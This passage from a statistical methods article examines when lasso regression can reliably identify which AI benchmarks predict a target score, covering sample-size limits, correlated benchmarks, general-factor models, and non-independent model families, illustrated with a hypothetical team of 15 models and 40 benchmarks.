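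Weaker effects quickly become impractical to detect. With σ at 0.5, an even chance of detecting a benchmark with a coefficient of 0.1 would require about 184 models. Halving the smallest coefficient of interest quadruples the number of models needed. Shortening the list of candidate benchmarks helps much less than adding models. Halving the list from 40 to 20 lowers the noise threshold from 0.70σ to 0.63σ, while doubling the number of models from 15 to 30 lowers it to 0.50σ.

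A low penalty lets in benchmarks that correlate with the target only by chance, and such correlations can be large in tables of this size. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) explains that if a benchmark is unrelated to a normally distributed target, their squared correlation across n models follows a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (n − 2)/2. With 15 models, the correlation for a single irrelevant benchmark exceeds 0.51 in absolute value only 5% of the time. But among 40 independent, irrelevant benchmarks, the largest absolute correlation is typically about 0.60, and it exceeds 0.75 in one table out of 20.

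A true correlation of 0.57 is therefore hard to distinguish from the largest of 40 chance correlations. Real benchmarks are correlated with one another, so there are fewer independent chances for a large correlation to arise by chance. If the 40 benchmarks behaved like 10 independent ones, the largest chance correlation would typically be about 0.48.

Combinations of irrelevant benchmarks fit even better. In the team's table, choosing the best of 40 and then adding the best second and third would typically "explain" roughly three-quarters of the target's variance by chance. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) shows this effect with the best combination of four irrelevant variables. *Guarding against Spurious Discoveries in High Dimensions* (2015) warns that even a correlation of 0.92 between a target and a fitted combination may not be noteworthy when there are many candidates. *Are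 Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) derives how large such correlations get when the target is independent of every predictor, which gives analysts a baseline for judging a fit.

### Limits that apply to every method

A better algorithm would not remove these limits. *Information-theoretic limits on sparsity recovery in the high-dimensional and noisy setting* (Wainwright, 2007) shows that, for independent normal predictors, even a method with unlimited computing time needs at least a constant times σ² log(p/k)/β² models to select reliably, where β is the smallest true coefficient. The paper does not specify the constant, so we can't use this bound to check whether 15 models are enough. But the bound grows with 1/β² for every method, not just the lasso. Wainwright's 2009 paper adds that, when k is small relative to p, the lasso needs at most a constant factor more models than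 the best possible method.

Verzelen (2010), in *Minimax risks for sparse regressions*, identifies a point beyond which the problem becomes far harder for every method. While k log(p/k) is small compared with n, the lowest worst-case error any method can achieve in predicting a new case grows in proportion to σ²k log(p/k)/n. Once k log(p/k) is large compared with n, that error grows exponentially with k log(p/k)/n. The error on the cases already in the table can still stay below σ² if σ is known, so a regression can predict well for the team's 15 models and badly for a new one.

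Verzelen's simulations show how abrupt the change can be. They used 50 cases and 5,000 independent candidates, with true coefficients nearly three times the noise threshold. Verzelen kept the first 50 candidates to enter the lasso as the penalty fell. This short list contained all the true predictors when there were only a few, but only about half of them when there were eight. A second experiment measured how large the coefficients had to be for the short list to catch 90% of the true predictors. When k, the number of true predictors, was small, the required size was close to the noise threshold. It rose sharply at k = 5, and at k = 6 it was at least 70 times the threshold.

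Verzelen derives a rule of thumb from these results that a problem is in the very hard range when k log(p/k)/n is at least 1/2. For 40 benchmarks and 15 models, the ratio is 0.25 with one true predictor, 0.40 with two and 0.52 with three. With two true predictors, 15 models are too few for exact selection by the lasso under Wainwright's threshold, but the problem is not yet in Verzelen's very hard range. With three, it is in that range as well. For the 14 models and nearly 60,000 questions, the ratio is already 0.79 with one true predictor.

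The lasso selects at most n predictors, where n is the number of models. To see why, suppose it selects 15 benchmarks on 15 models. The standardised columns have only 14 independent dimensions, so the 15 coefficients can move in some direction without changing any prediction. A small move in that direction also leaves the penalty unchanged, because otherwise moving one way or the other would lower the objective, and the solution would not be the minimum. The coefficients can therefore keep moving in that direction, with the objective unchanged, until one of them reaches zero.

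The same argument works for any larger selection, so there is always a solution with at most n benchmarks, or n − 1 if the regression has an intercept. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Ryan Tibshirani, 2012) shows that the solution is almost certainly unique when scores come from a continuous distribution. If 20 of the team's 40 benchmarks mattered, the lasso would miss at least six of them.

### A check before fitting

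An analyst can do most of this check with n and p alone. The table gives the largest number of true predictors that satisfies Wainwright's formula, the noise threshold, and the typical largest correlation among independent, irrelevant candidates with continuous scores.

| Models | Candidates | True predictors supported | Noise threshold | Typical largest chance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
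| 15 | 40 | 1 | 0.70σ | 0.60 |
| 15 | 22 | 2 | 0.64σ | 0.56 |
| 30 | 40 | 3 | 0.50σ | 0.43 |
| 84 | 133 | 7 | 0.34σ | 0.30 |
| 14 | About 60,000 | 0 | 1.25σ | 0.90 |

The analyst should first write down how many benchmarks could plausibly matter and how small an effect would be worth finding. If more benchmarks could matter than the number supported, or the effect is below the noise threshold, the table is too small for the lasso to identify the right benchmarks. The residual standard deviation σ is unknown before fitting, so it is sensible to try several values. A value of 0.5 means that the true predictors explain 75% of the target's variance, which is already optimistic for many targets.

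Next, the analyst shuffles the actual target scores among the models, records the largest absolute correlation between the shuffled scores and any benchmark, and repeats this 1,000 times. Shuffling preserves the correlations among the benchmarks, so it gives a more realistic baseline than the table's last column. If the largest correlation in the real data does not exceed about 95% of the recorded values, no single benchmark's correlation with the target can be distinguished from chance. When models come in families, however, shuffling makes large chance correlations look rarer than they are, because it treats the models as interchangeable.

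The imaginary team has enough models for one true predictor only if its 15 models count as 15 independent cases. If the three models in each family were so alike that they counted as one, n would be 5, which is too few for even one predictor under the formula.

If the 15 models are close to independent, the team could have enough models for two true predictors by cutting the list to 22 benchmarks, or for three by cutting it to nine. It would have to choose the benchmarks without looking at the target scores, for example by reliability or subject matter. If it kept the 22 benchmarks that correlate best with the target, it would also keep the strongest chance correlations, so p in the formula would still be 40.

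## Checking whether correlated benchmarks can be told apart

The model counts from Wainwright's formula assume uncorrelated benchmarks, but the average correlation among Zhu's twelve benchmarks was 0.79. With correlations this high, an irrelevant benchmark can resemble a mixture of the relevant ones so closely that the lasso selects it, no matter how many models there are.

### The irrepresentable condition

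Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, identified when this happens and named the requirement for avoiding it the irrepresentable condition. Meinshausen and Bühlmann independently found a similar condition for a related problem. To check it, take an irrelevant benchmark j and predict its standardised scores from those of the k relevant benchmarks by least squares. If the resulting weights are w₁ to wₖ, the condition is

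|w₁s₁ + … + wₖsₖ| ≤ 1 − η for every irrelevant benchmark j

where sᵢ is +1 if relevant benchmark i has a positive true coefficient and −1 if it has a negative one. The margin η must be above zero. In matrix notation, the left side is |C₂₁C₁₁⁻¹s|, where C₁₁ contains the correlations among the relevant benchmarks and C₂₁ those between irrelevant and relevant ones.

The limit is 1 because the lasso shrinks coefficients. Suppose it has selected only the relevant benchmarks. Shrinkage leaves part of the target unexplained, and each relevant benchmark's covariance with that part is λ or −λ, depending on the sign of its coefficient. Apart from noise, an irrelevant benchmark's covariance with the unexplained part is therefore λ times the signed sum of weights. The lasso keeps a coefficient at zero only if this covariance is no larger than λ in size, so the irrelevant benchmark enters if the signed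 sum is larger than 1 in size. Changing the penalty level does not help, because the covariance and the threshold are both proportional to λ.

Zhao and Yu demonstrated this with 1,000 cases and three predictors. The third predictor was two-thirds of the first plus two-thirds of the second, plus noise, and had no effect of its own. When the true coefficients of the first two were 2 and 3, the signed sum of the weights was 4/3, and the lasso selected the third predictor first and never dropped it. When the coefficients were −2 and 3, the weights cancelled, and the lasso could select the right pair. Benchmarks of useful abilities will usually have positive coefficients, so their weights are unlikely to cancel.

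An analyst does not know which benchmarks are relevant, or their signs. *Constraints and Conditions* (2016) gives a version of the condition that covers every combination of signs. It requires the absolute weights to add up to less than 1. A computer can easily check this for all 780 pairs and 9,880 triples of the team's 40 benchmarks. Passing this check rules out false selections only when the noise is small enough.

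### Equally correlated benchmarks

If every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation r, and the k relevant benchmarks have coefficients of the same sign, the signed sum is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.79 and three relevant benchmarks, this is 2.37/2.58, or about 0.92, so the condition holds by a margin of only 0.08.

| Correlation between benchmarks | Margin, one true predictor | Margin, two | Margin, three |
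|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

When the margin η is small, a little noise can make lasso select an irrelevant benchmark. The benchmark's covariance with the unexplained part of the target can already be as high as (1 − η)λ, so an additional chance covariance of just ηλ can be enough. Raising λ would leave room for more noise, but it would also exclude relevant benchmarks. At a given λ, halving η means that chance covariances must be half as large, which requires four times as many models because these covariances shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

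Wainwright proves how many models are sufficient for correlated normal predictors, and the main term in the formula is likewise divided by the square of the margin. For three true predictors among 40, a margin of 0.08 raises that term from about 22 models to about 3,300. The formula also includes the ratio of the largest eigenvalue for all the benchmarks to the smallest for the relevant ones, which brings the total to nearly 500,000. That many models are enough but may be far more than necessary. The accompanying lower bound guarantees failure only below about four models, so the theory doesn't determine how many the team needs.

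Zhao and Yu simulated how the lasso's success varies with the margin, using 100 cases and 32 predictors, five of them relevant, with little noise and 100 different patterns of correlation. The lasso nearly always had a correct solution at some penalty level when the margin was well above 0.2, and rarely when it was well below −0.3. The success rate rose most steeply around zero, so a margin of 0.08 is in the range where small changes in the correlations matter most.

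With 15 models, those changes can come from chance alone. Even if every true correlation were 0.79, each of the 37 irrelevant benchmarks would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of a signed sum above 1 in the team's table, so a few would usually exceed 1.

### Composite indices

The leaderboard that Zhu uses lists an aggregate index alongside individual benchmark scores. Including such an index among the candidates can make the condition fail.

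Suppose an index is the average of two true predictors, A and B, which correlate at 0.79. Differences between A and B partly cancel in the average, so its standard deviation is √((1 + 0.79)/2), or about 0.95. When the index is standardised, it equals 0.53 times A plus 0.53 times B. These weights sum to about 1.06, so the condition fails, and adding more models does not help.

If the target depends on 0.5 times A plus 0.5 times B, the lasso can make the same predictions with a coefficient of 0.95 on the index alone. This reduces the penalty from λ to 0.95λ, so the lasso selects the index and leaves out both true predictors. No method can tell the two descriptions apart by their fit, because their predictions are identical. In Zhao and Yu's example, by contrast, the third predictor contained its own noise, so least squares on the 1,000 cases could have shown that it was irrelevant.

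An index can cause trouble even when most of its components are irrelevant. If it averages ten benchmarks that all correlate with each other at 0.79, the signed sum is about 1.01 when only two of them matter and 1.05 when three do. Selecting the index would not save the team money, since calculating it requires running all ten benchmarks.

### Why predictions can still be good

Replacing a benchmark with a close substitute changes the selection completely but may barely change the predictions. *On the Prediction Performance of the Lasso* proves a version of this. If some set of s benchmarks reproduces all the others exactly, the expected prediction error at any penalty level λ is at most

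2λ²s/ν² + 2σ²s/n

where ν is smaller when the s benchmarks are themselves nearly redundant. With λ near the noise threshold, this bound shrinks at the fast rate, and it does not matter which benchmarks the lasso selects. The paper extends the result to benchmarks that the set reproduces only approximately.

Moderate correlations can be worse for prediction than very high ones. Hebiri and Lederer (2012) argued in *How Correlations Influence Lasso Prediction* that the lasso predicts well at any degree of correlation if the penalty is suitable. Their later paper with Dalalyan, the source of the bound above, gives a counterexample with two relevant predictors, in which every correlation is either 0 or 0.5. If the noise has variance 1, the lasso's error at any penalty level is at least 1/(2√(2n)) with probability at least one half. For n = 15 models, that minimum is only 0.09, so it is a minor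 concern for the team.

Different selections also predict about equally well in real score matrices. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* compares two rules, neither of them a lasso, for choosing five benchmarks from a sparse table of 118 models and 114 benchmarks. The rules share only 21% of their choices, but the benchmarks they choose explain 61% and 59% of the variance in the scores to be predicted, and the difference is not statistically significant. On a complete table of thousands of models and 57 knowledge-test subjects, the rules share 80% of their choices.

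### Remedies and their costs

**Removing composites** is the simplest remedy. A composite that is an exact average of benchmarks already in the table adds no information. If some of its components are missing from the table, the composite may contain information about them, and removing it could make predictions worse. An analyst who only wants predictions can keep the composite.

Merging near-duplicate benchmarks also removes choices that the data cannot settle. Zeng and Papailiopoulos merge them partly because one version's score can nearly be inferred from another's, which would make prediction look too easy. After merging, however, the analysis can no longer show which version matters.

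Analysts should merge only benchmarks that are real duplicates. If they average pairs of benchmarks in a table where every correlation is 0.79, the correlation between the averages rises to 0.88, because averaging removes some of what distinguishes each benchmark. The margin for three true predictors then falls from 0.08 to 0.04.

**The elastic net** tends to keep correlated benchmarks together, which statisticians call the grouping effect. For two selected benchmarks with correlation r and coefficients of the same sign, the coefficients differ by at most

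R√(2(1 − r))/(λ(1 − α))

where R is the root mean squared error of the fit. Identical benchmarks therefore get equal coefficients, while the lasso, with α = 1, has no such limit. The grouping makes the selection less arbitrary, but it can bring in irrelevant benchmarks. Suppose that A has a true coefficient of 0.6 and B is an irrelevant benchmark that correlates with A at 0.95. With unlimited data and a penalty level of 0.2, the lasso gives A a coefficient of 0.40 and B zero. The elastic net with λ = 0.4 and α = 0.5 gives them 0.24 and 0.12. A careful analyst would report that at least one of the two seems to matter, without saying which.

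**The group lasso** selects whole groups that the analyst has defined in advance, such as coding or mathematics benchmarks. It replaces the lasso penalty with

λ Σ_g √m_g √(Σⱼ βⱼ²)

where m_g is the number of benchmarks in group g and the inner sum covers that group. Either every coefficient in a group is zero or, in general, none is. This can answer whether coding benchmarks matter, but not which one, and the analyst must choose the groups without looking at the target.

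Grouping benchmarks helps only if they correlate more strongly within groups than between them. Zhu finds that economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work and tool use, correlate with academic ones almost as strongly as with one another. If every pair of benchmarks correlated at 0.79, the averages of two groups of five would correlate at 0.95, so the groups would be harder to tell apart than individual benchmarks.

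**The adaptive lasso** starts with a first estimate bⱼ of each coefficient, then uses the penalty λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|/|bⱼ|. This penalty shrinks coefficients with large first estimates only a little, which leaves less of the target unexplained for irrelevant benchmarks to fit. *Quasi-Likelihood and/or Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (2012) notes that this method, or dropping small lasso coefficients and refitting, often improves selection under much weaker conditions than the irrepresentable condition.

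A good first estimate is hard to get from 15 models and 40 benchmarks. Least squares can't provide one, so an analyst might start with ridge. In the example where the index is the average of A and B, ridge gives the index a coefficient 6% larger than either component's at every penalty level. The adaptive lasso therefore penalizes the index less than A or B, which strengthens the preference for the index and raises the signed sum, adjusted for the new penalties, from 1.06 to 1.12. Starting from the lasso is no better, because it estimates zero for both A and B, which makes their penalties infinite.

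Another option is to use the lasso as a filter. *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008) suggests selecting a small set that probably contains the true predictors and some irrelevant ones, then choosing among them in a second step. This makes sense when there are enough models for the first set to contain the true predictors. With 15 models, the second step would use the same scarce data to choose between the same highly correlated benchmarks.

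### Dropping one model at a time

The team can check for arbitrary selections by refitting the lasso 15 times at the same penalty level, leaving out a different model each time. If two benchmarks are hard to tell apart, the lasso may switch from one to the other when a model is removed.

Suppose benchmark A has a correlation of 0.80 with the target and benchmark B has 0.77, so the lasso selects A first. One strong model is 2 standard deviations above average on both A and the target, but only 1.2 on B. Without that model, the correlations are 0.72 for A and 0.75 for B, and the lasso selects B first. If a team had told its training staff to work on the ability A measures, that advice would have depended on one model.

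A selection that changes this easily cannot support a claim about an individual benchmark, though the team may still be able to say that A or B is useful for prediction. A stable selection can also be wrong. For example, the lasso would select the average of A and B in all 15 refits if it were included as a predictor, so the team should remove composites before running this check. More formal stability measures refit the regression on many random subsets of the models.

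## Testing whether a few benchmarks or a general factor carries the signal

Benchmarks can be hard to tell apart because they all measure much the same thing. If the target measures it too, there may be no short list of relevant benchmarks for the lasso to find.

### Two accounts of the same table

The lasso relies on a sparse account of the table, in which the target score of model i is

yᵢ = Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ + εᵢ

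where xᵢⱼ is the model's standardised score on benchmark j, εᵢ is the residual, and only k of the coefficients βⱼ differ from zero. In the factor account, each model has a hidden level of overall capability, fᵢ, and the benchmarks and the target all reflect it:

xᵢⱼ = bⱼfᵢ + uᵢⱼ

yᵢ = γfᵢ + εᵢ

The number bⱼ is the loading of benchmark j on this general factor, and uᵢⱼ is everything else in the score, including specific skills and score error. A second factor would add another term of the same kind to each equation.

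Nobody observes f, so a regression has to estimate it from the benchmarks. Each benchmark is a noisy reading of f, and the best estimate averages all of them. If f and every benchmark have variance 1, and the u terms are uncorrelated with f, with one another and with the residual, the best coefficients with unlimited data are

βⱼ = γwⱼ/(1 + Σₗ bₗwₗ), where wⱼ = bⱼ/(1 − bⱼ²)

When a general factor carries the signal, a benchmark's coefficient is zero only if its loading on that factor is zero. If the 40 benchmarks and the target all correlate with one another at 0.79, each benchmark has a coefficient of about 0.025. With 15 models, the noise threshold in this example is about 0.32, or 13 times as large.

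A lasso would still select something, and its predictions could be good, because almost any few benchmarks will do.

| Benchmarks in the regression | Share of target variance explained, with unlimited data |
|---|---|
| Any 1 | 62% |
| Any 3 | 73% |
| Any 5 | 75% |
| All 40 | 78% |

All 9,880 possible sets of three benchmarks predict equally well here, and the lasso's selection among them depends on chance. A low held-out error therefore can't confirm that only a few benchmarks carry the signal.

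When benchmarks load unequally on the general factor, the lasso's selection is more stable but no more meaningful. A benchmark with a loading of 0.95 gets about seven times the coefficient of one with a loading of 0.70. Its loading may be higher because it has more questions, and so less score error. The lasso will tend to select it because it measures overall capability more precisely, even if the skill it tests has no special connection to the target.

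### How strong the general factor is

Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of the scores in their public matrix, then predicted them using different numbers of factors. The error was lowest with two factors, on both raw and logit scores. All 133 benchmarks load on the first factor with the same sign and at similar size. However, they computed these loadings after filling the matrix's gaps using two factors, which could have produced some of the agreement. When they used only reported scores, 131 of the 133 benchmarks still correlated positively with the models' positions on the first factor. The second factor separates long-context and coding tests from agentic search and competition mathematics, rather than ranking models by strength.

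More than two factors may exist even though the error is lowest with two. With less than a quarter of the cells filled, estimating a real but weak third factor could add more error than the factor removes.

They also examined small tables with no missing scores, and two components explained more than 90% of the variance in each. For 13 benchmarks on six models, the share was 95.9%. This is weak evidence for two factors, because six models can differ in at most five dimensions once each benchmark's mean is subtracted. Even in 13 columns of unrelated noise with equal variances, two components would typically explain about 65%. The first component alone explained 89.6%, compared with about 40% for noise, so these tables do support one strong factor.

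A general factor also implies that the choice of benchmark hardly matters. In *SimBA*, Subramani, Gomez and Diab (2025) looked for the smallest set of tests whose model win rates correlate at 0.95 or more with those from a whole suite. One test out of 16 was enough for the HELM suite, and one subject out of 58 for the knowledge test MMLU. Random selection did almost as well, needing an average of 2.5 tests for HELM and 2.3 subjects for MMLU. BigBenchLite, a more varied suite, needed 21 of its 74 tests, and in 62% of its test pairs, neither test explained half the variance of the other.

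In Zhu's complete table of 96 rows and twelve benchmarks, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated. To count the factors, Zhu compared the table's eigenvalues (the variance explained by each component, in units of one benchmark) with those of random tables of the same shape. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, far above the random cut-off of 1.79. The second was 0.91, below its cut-off of 1.57, so only the first factor passed. In a separate fit with three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share. This factor partly tracks release date.

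Zhu then tested whether one number per model is enough for prediction. Zhu predicted each of the four economic benchmarks from the other eleven, summarized either as a plain average or as three estimated factors. With ridge regression, the average explained 77% of the variance in held-out scores. Using three factors lowered the squared error by 0.037, from about 0.23 to 0.19, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. The eight other benchmarks showed a similar gain. With two kinds of tree-based regression, three factors instead raised the error, by 0.23 and 0.18. Those methods predicted worse overall, so the ridge result deserves more weight, but the advantage of extra factors clearly depends on the method.

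Earlier studies also found a dominant factor, but they differ in how many other factors they found. By Zhu's account, Ilić and Gignac (2024) found an average correlation of 0.73 across 591 models and 12 tests, while Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors in 27 tasks on 29 models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reports a single factor with 72% of the shared variance on a public leaderboard. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when the part of each score predicted by a scaling law was removed. A study of 60 models on 44 benchmarks found eight factors. Zhu attributes such differences as much to the rules for counting factors as to the data.

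These results make it sensible to start by assuming a general factor for a broad set of capability benchmarks, but they are less decisive about any particular target. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also predicted each benchmark's hidden scores from up to seven of the benchmarks most correlated with it. The median error was 4.64 points, compared with 4.62 for the best two-factor method, although these regressions could predict only 84% of the hidden scores. The similar errors don't show which account is right, because a few benchmarks can predict well under either one. Zhu's table and the one Zeng and Papailiopoulos used also cover a wide range of ability. The public matrix runs from one-billion-parameter models to frontier models, so a team comparing 15 models of similar strength would probably find a weaker general factor.

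### The dispute over assuming sparsity

Economists have argued about the same choice, and Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri tested both accounts in *Economic predictions with big data: The illusion of sparsity*. In their Bayesian regression, each coefficient is zero with probability 1 − q and otherwise comes from a normal distribution centred on zero. They put a uniform prior on q, so the regression could turn out sparse or dense. It was clearly sparse in only one of six economic data sets.

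Fava and Lopes (2020) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity* that this method has trouble distinguishing a zero coefficient from a tiny one. In a financial data set with 16 predictors, two had inclusion probabilities of 46% and 44% although their estimated coefficients clustered evenly around zero. When they added two columns of random numbers, the regression included them 12% to 21% of the time in two data sets and more often in others. With a heavier-tailed prior, it selected fewer predictors. Yet their reanalysis didn't reveal a clear sparse pattern either. How sparse the data looked depended partly on the prior, and it would depend on the prior even more with 15 models.

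Some of the disagreement is about how strict sparsity has to be. *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About* (2019) notes that approximate sparsity, where a few predictors matter substantially and many matter very little, is often enough, but calls even this a very strong assumption. In the example with equal correlations, any three benchmarks approximate the best prediction quite well, but this approximation is useful only for forecasting.

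Sparsity also depends on which scores are used as columns. Suppose a coding test has an easy half and a hard half, and the target depends only on the easy half. If the columns are the two halves, the model needs one coefficient. If they are the average of the two halves and the hard half, it needs two, because the easy-half score is twice the average minus the hard-half score. Least squares gives the same predictions with either set of columns, but the lasso generally doesn't.

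Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2023), in *The Fragility of Sparsity*, measured how much such choices matter in three published studies. One examined whether the deaths of semi-skilled white soldiers in the Second World War opened semi-skilled jobs to Black workers in the American South. The sparse estimate of the effect was 0.548, with a standard error of 0.167. Different ways of dropping redundant columns gave estimates from 0.242 to 0.657, though none would change a least-squares estimate.

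They also built two tests of sparsity. One checks whether the lasso leaves much more of the outcome unexplained than least squares does, and the other checks whether the two methods' estimates differ by more than sparsity would allow. The tests tended to reject sparsity in all three studies. Both tests need more cases than predictors, so the imaginary team cannot use them on 40 benchmarks and 15 models. For the same reason, the team cannot run least squares instead, as this work usually recommends.

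### Removing the factor before fitting the lasso

The two accounts can both be partly right. A target might depend mostly on overall capability, plus one or two specific skills:

yᵢ = φfᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ + εᵢ

The model reduces to the sparse account when φ is zero and to the factor account when every βⱼ is zero. *Factor-Adjusted Regularized Model Selection* (Fan, Ke and Wang, 2016) describes a way to look for the specific skills after removing the general factor. Applied to a score matrix, the method has four steps.

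1. Standardise the benchmarks and choose the number of factors. One rule divides each eigenvalue by the next and stops where the ratio is largest. In Zhu's table, the first ratio is 9.53/0.91, or about 10, which is a strong case for one factor.
2. Estimate each model's position on the factors by principal components, which are the weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture the most variance.
3. Regress every benchmark on the estimated factors and keep the leftovers. Do the same for the target.
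4. Run the lasso on the leftovers.

If the lasso then selects a coding benchmark, models that code better than their overall capability predicts also do better than predicted on the target. This is closer to what the training staff want to know.

Adjusting for a common factor can greatly improve selection. If one factor causes all the correlations between benchmarks, the parts of the scores that remain after removing it are uncorrelated, and the irrepresentable condition's margin for three true predictors rises from 0.08 to 1. In a simulation with a yes-or-no outcome, 200 cases and 300 predictors that all correlated at 0.8, the adjusted method selected exactly the right three predictors 93% of the time, compared with 7% for the ordinary lasso. With uncorrelated predictors, the rates were 97% for the adjusted method and 95% for the ordinary lasso, so the adjustment did not make selection worse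 when there was no factor to remove.

Removing the factor does not make small effects easier to find. *Robust high dimensional factor models with applications to statistical machine learning* (2018) gives the smallest coefficient the method needs as a multiple of √(log p/n), the same rate as for the ordinary lasso. The multiple can be larger because removing the factor removes most of each benchmark's variance. When benchmarks correlate at 0.79, only 21% of the variance is left. With 15 models and 40 benchmarks, a coefficient must then reach about 1.5σ to have a 50% chance of being selected, compared with 0.70σ when the benchmarks are uncorrelated.

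Removing the general factor also makes score error a larger share of the remaining variance. If a benchmark has a reliability of 0.89, 11% of its variance is error. If the factor accounts for 79% of the variance, that error makes up more than half of the remaining 21%, which therefore has a reliability of only about 0.48.

Fan, Lou and Yu (2022), in *Are Latent Factor Regression and Sparse Regression Adequate?*, use the combined equation to test each account. To test the sparse one, they split the cases into two groups and use the first to shortlist predictors after removing the factors. In the second group, they regress the target on the shortlisted predictors, then add the estimated factors and measure how much the squared error falls. If the sparse account is right, the fall divided by the noise variance approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as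 there are factors. A fall too large for that distribution is evidence that the factors matter beyond the shortlisted predictors. The split is needed because shortlisting and testing on the same cases rejected the sparse account far too often.

They applied both tests to about 130 monthly US economic indicators, with housing starts and a Treasury interest rate as targets in two periods each. The tests rejected the factor account in all four cases and the sparse account in three. The combined regression also predicted later months best, explaining 63% to 71% of the variance, compared with 45% to 63% for the sparse regression and 12% to 43% for the factor regression. Economic indicators, like benchmarks, share a few strong factors, but these targets depended on more than those factors. A strong general factor among the predictors therefore does not prove that the factor account holds for a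 particular target.

### Estimating factors from 15 models

The imaginary team could not run that test with only 15 models. The test's simulations had n = 250 cases and used n^0.8 of them to choose the shortlist. The same rule would use about eight of the 15 models, leaving seven to estimate an intercept and coefficients for the factor and every shortlisted benchmark.

Factor-adjusted selection has a similar problem. In one of Fan, Ke and Wang's simulations, with 500 predictors, ten of which mattered, it was reliable only with more than about 100 cases. In their theory, the average squared error in the leftovers is a multiple of log p/n + 1/p. For the team this sum is 0.27, which exceeds the leftovers' variance of 0.21, so the theory doesn't guarantee that the leftovers are estimated accurately.

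A strong general factor is easy to estimate. In the example where every correlation is 0.79, the average of 40 benchmarks tracks the factor almost perfectly. More elaborate estimates can do worse. When Zhu used only the first estimated factor to predict economic benchmarks, it explained 11% of the variance, while the plain average explained 77%. Zhu notes that the leading direction of the fitted solution is weakly determined, even with 96 rows.

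Finding a second factor is much harder. In a random table of 40 benchmarks and 15 models, the second eigenvalue can reach about 6. If the real benchmarks correlate at 0.79 on average, the first factor accounts for about 32 of the 40 units of variance, and a second factor would need about three-quarters of the remaining 8 to pass Zhu's rule. The team would almost certainly miss a split between coding and mathematics like the one in the public matrix, and that split would leave the residuals correlated after the first factor is removed.

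Chance correlations also reappear. After the team removes the mean and one factor, its 15 models have only 13 dimensions left. Even if the true residuals were unrelated, the largest of the 780 correlations between them would typically be about 0.78, close to the average correlation that the adjustment was meant to remove. Results on individual questions contain more information than total scores. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (Huang and Gu, 2026) uses them to put confidence intervals on models' hidden capabilities, but its simplified theory assumes that the numbers of models and questions are comparable.

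The team can still run a rougher check by fitting a regression on three randomly chosen benchmarks, repeating this many times, and comparing the errors on held-out models with those from the lasso's selection. The lasso's selection should be redone each time without the held-out models. If the lasso's benchmarks predict no better than a typical random three, the team has no reason from this table to single them out.

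The other check uses the average of the 40 standardised scores as the general factor. The team regresses the target and each benchmark on this average, then finds the benchmark whose residuals correlate most strongly with the target's. With 40 unrelated sets of residuals, the largest correlation would typically be about 0.62 by chance, so only a correlation well above that counts as evidence of a specific skill. If no benchmark reaches that level, a specific skill may still matter, but 15 models are too few to identify it.

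## Allowing for models that are not independent

The calculations so far have mostly treated the team's 15 models as independent, but the models come from five families of three. If one model does better on the target than its benchmark scores predict, the other two in its family probably do too. The 15 rows then give the lasso less evidence about which benchmarks matter than 15 independent rows would.

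### Why related models share residuals

Suppose a developer trains a base model on an unusually large collection of software bugs and their fixes. All three models built on that base model might beat their predicted scores on the software-engineering target by four or five points. Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, can pass the same advantage to a different developer's models. Two developers who train on the same public data can also have models with similar residuals. Several reasoning settings of one model are the extreme case, because they share all their weights.

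Shared residuals are a different problem from correlated benchmarks, since mathematics and coding scores can be hard to tell apart even in a table of unrelated models. Shared residuals also differ from score error, because repeating the tests indefinitely would average out score error but leave the advantage from the bug-fixing data.

Problems arise when residuals are more alike within some groups of models than between them. A residual that every model shares is not a problem, because the intercept absorbs it.

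### Where the lasso's guarantees use independence

The prediction guarantee requires the penalty level λ to be at least as large as the chance covariance between each benchmark and the residuals. The rest of the proof works for any residuals, so independence matters only for working out how large these covariances get.

For a standardised benchmark x, the covariance is (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢεᵢ, and its variance is σ²/n if the residuals are independent. Now suppose that each family has m models, that siblings' benchmark scores have a correlation of ρₓ, and that their residuals have a correlation of ρₑ. The products xᵢεᵢ of two siblings then have a covariance of ρₓρₑσ². Each model has m − 1 siblings, so the variance becomes

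(σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρₓρₑ]

With three models per family and correlations of 0.8 and 0.6, the factor in brackets is 1 + 2 × 0.48 = 1.96. Chance covariances are therefore 1.4 times as large as before, and the noise threshold for the team's table rises from 0.70σ to 0.98σ. If the analyst leaves λ at 0.70σ, the probability that all 40 chance covariances stay below it falls from about 77% to about 12%, assuming the 40 are independent of one another. Raising λ to 0.98σ brings the probability back to about 77%, but the lasso then has only an even chance of finding a benchmark with a coefficient of 0.98σ.

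The factor also differs between benchmarks. *When Does Heteroskedasticity Matter?* (2026) gives an example with 40 clusters of ten cases, in which residuals within a cluster have a correlation of 0.77. The factor is 7.94 for a predictor that is constant within each cluster, but 0.23 for one that varies only within clusters, because comparing two members of a cluster cancels the residual they share.

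If all 40 benchmarks have the same penalty level, false selections will therefore tend to be benchmarks that distinguish families. At λ = 0.70σ, an irrelevant benchmark is about ten times as likely to exceed the threshold by chance when siblings always score the same on it as when their scores are no more alike than those of unrelated models.

### How many models the table is worth

The 15 models provide about as much information on the benchmark's coefficient as 7.7 independent models would (15 / 1.96). Wainwright's formula requires 9.3 models to find one true predictor among 40, so by this rough substitution the team has too few models to find even one. Large chance correlations also become more common. With eight independent models, the largest correlation between the outcome and any of 40 irrelevant benchmarks is typically about 0.80, compared with 0.60 for 15.

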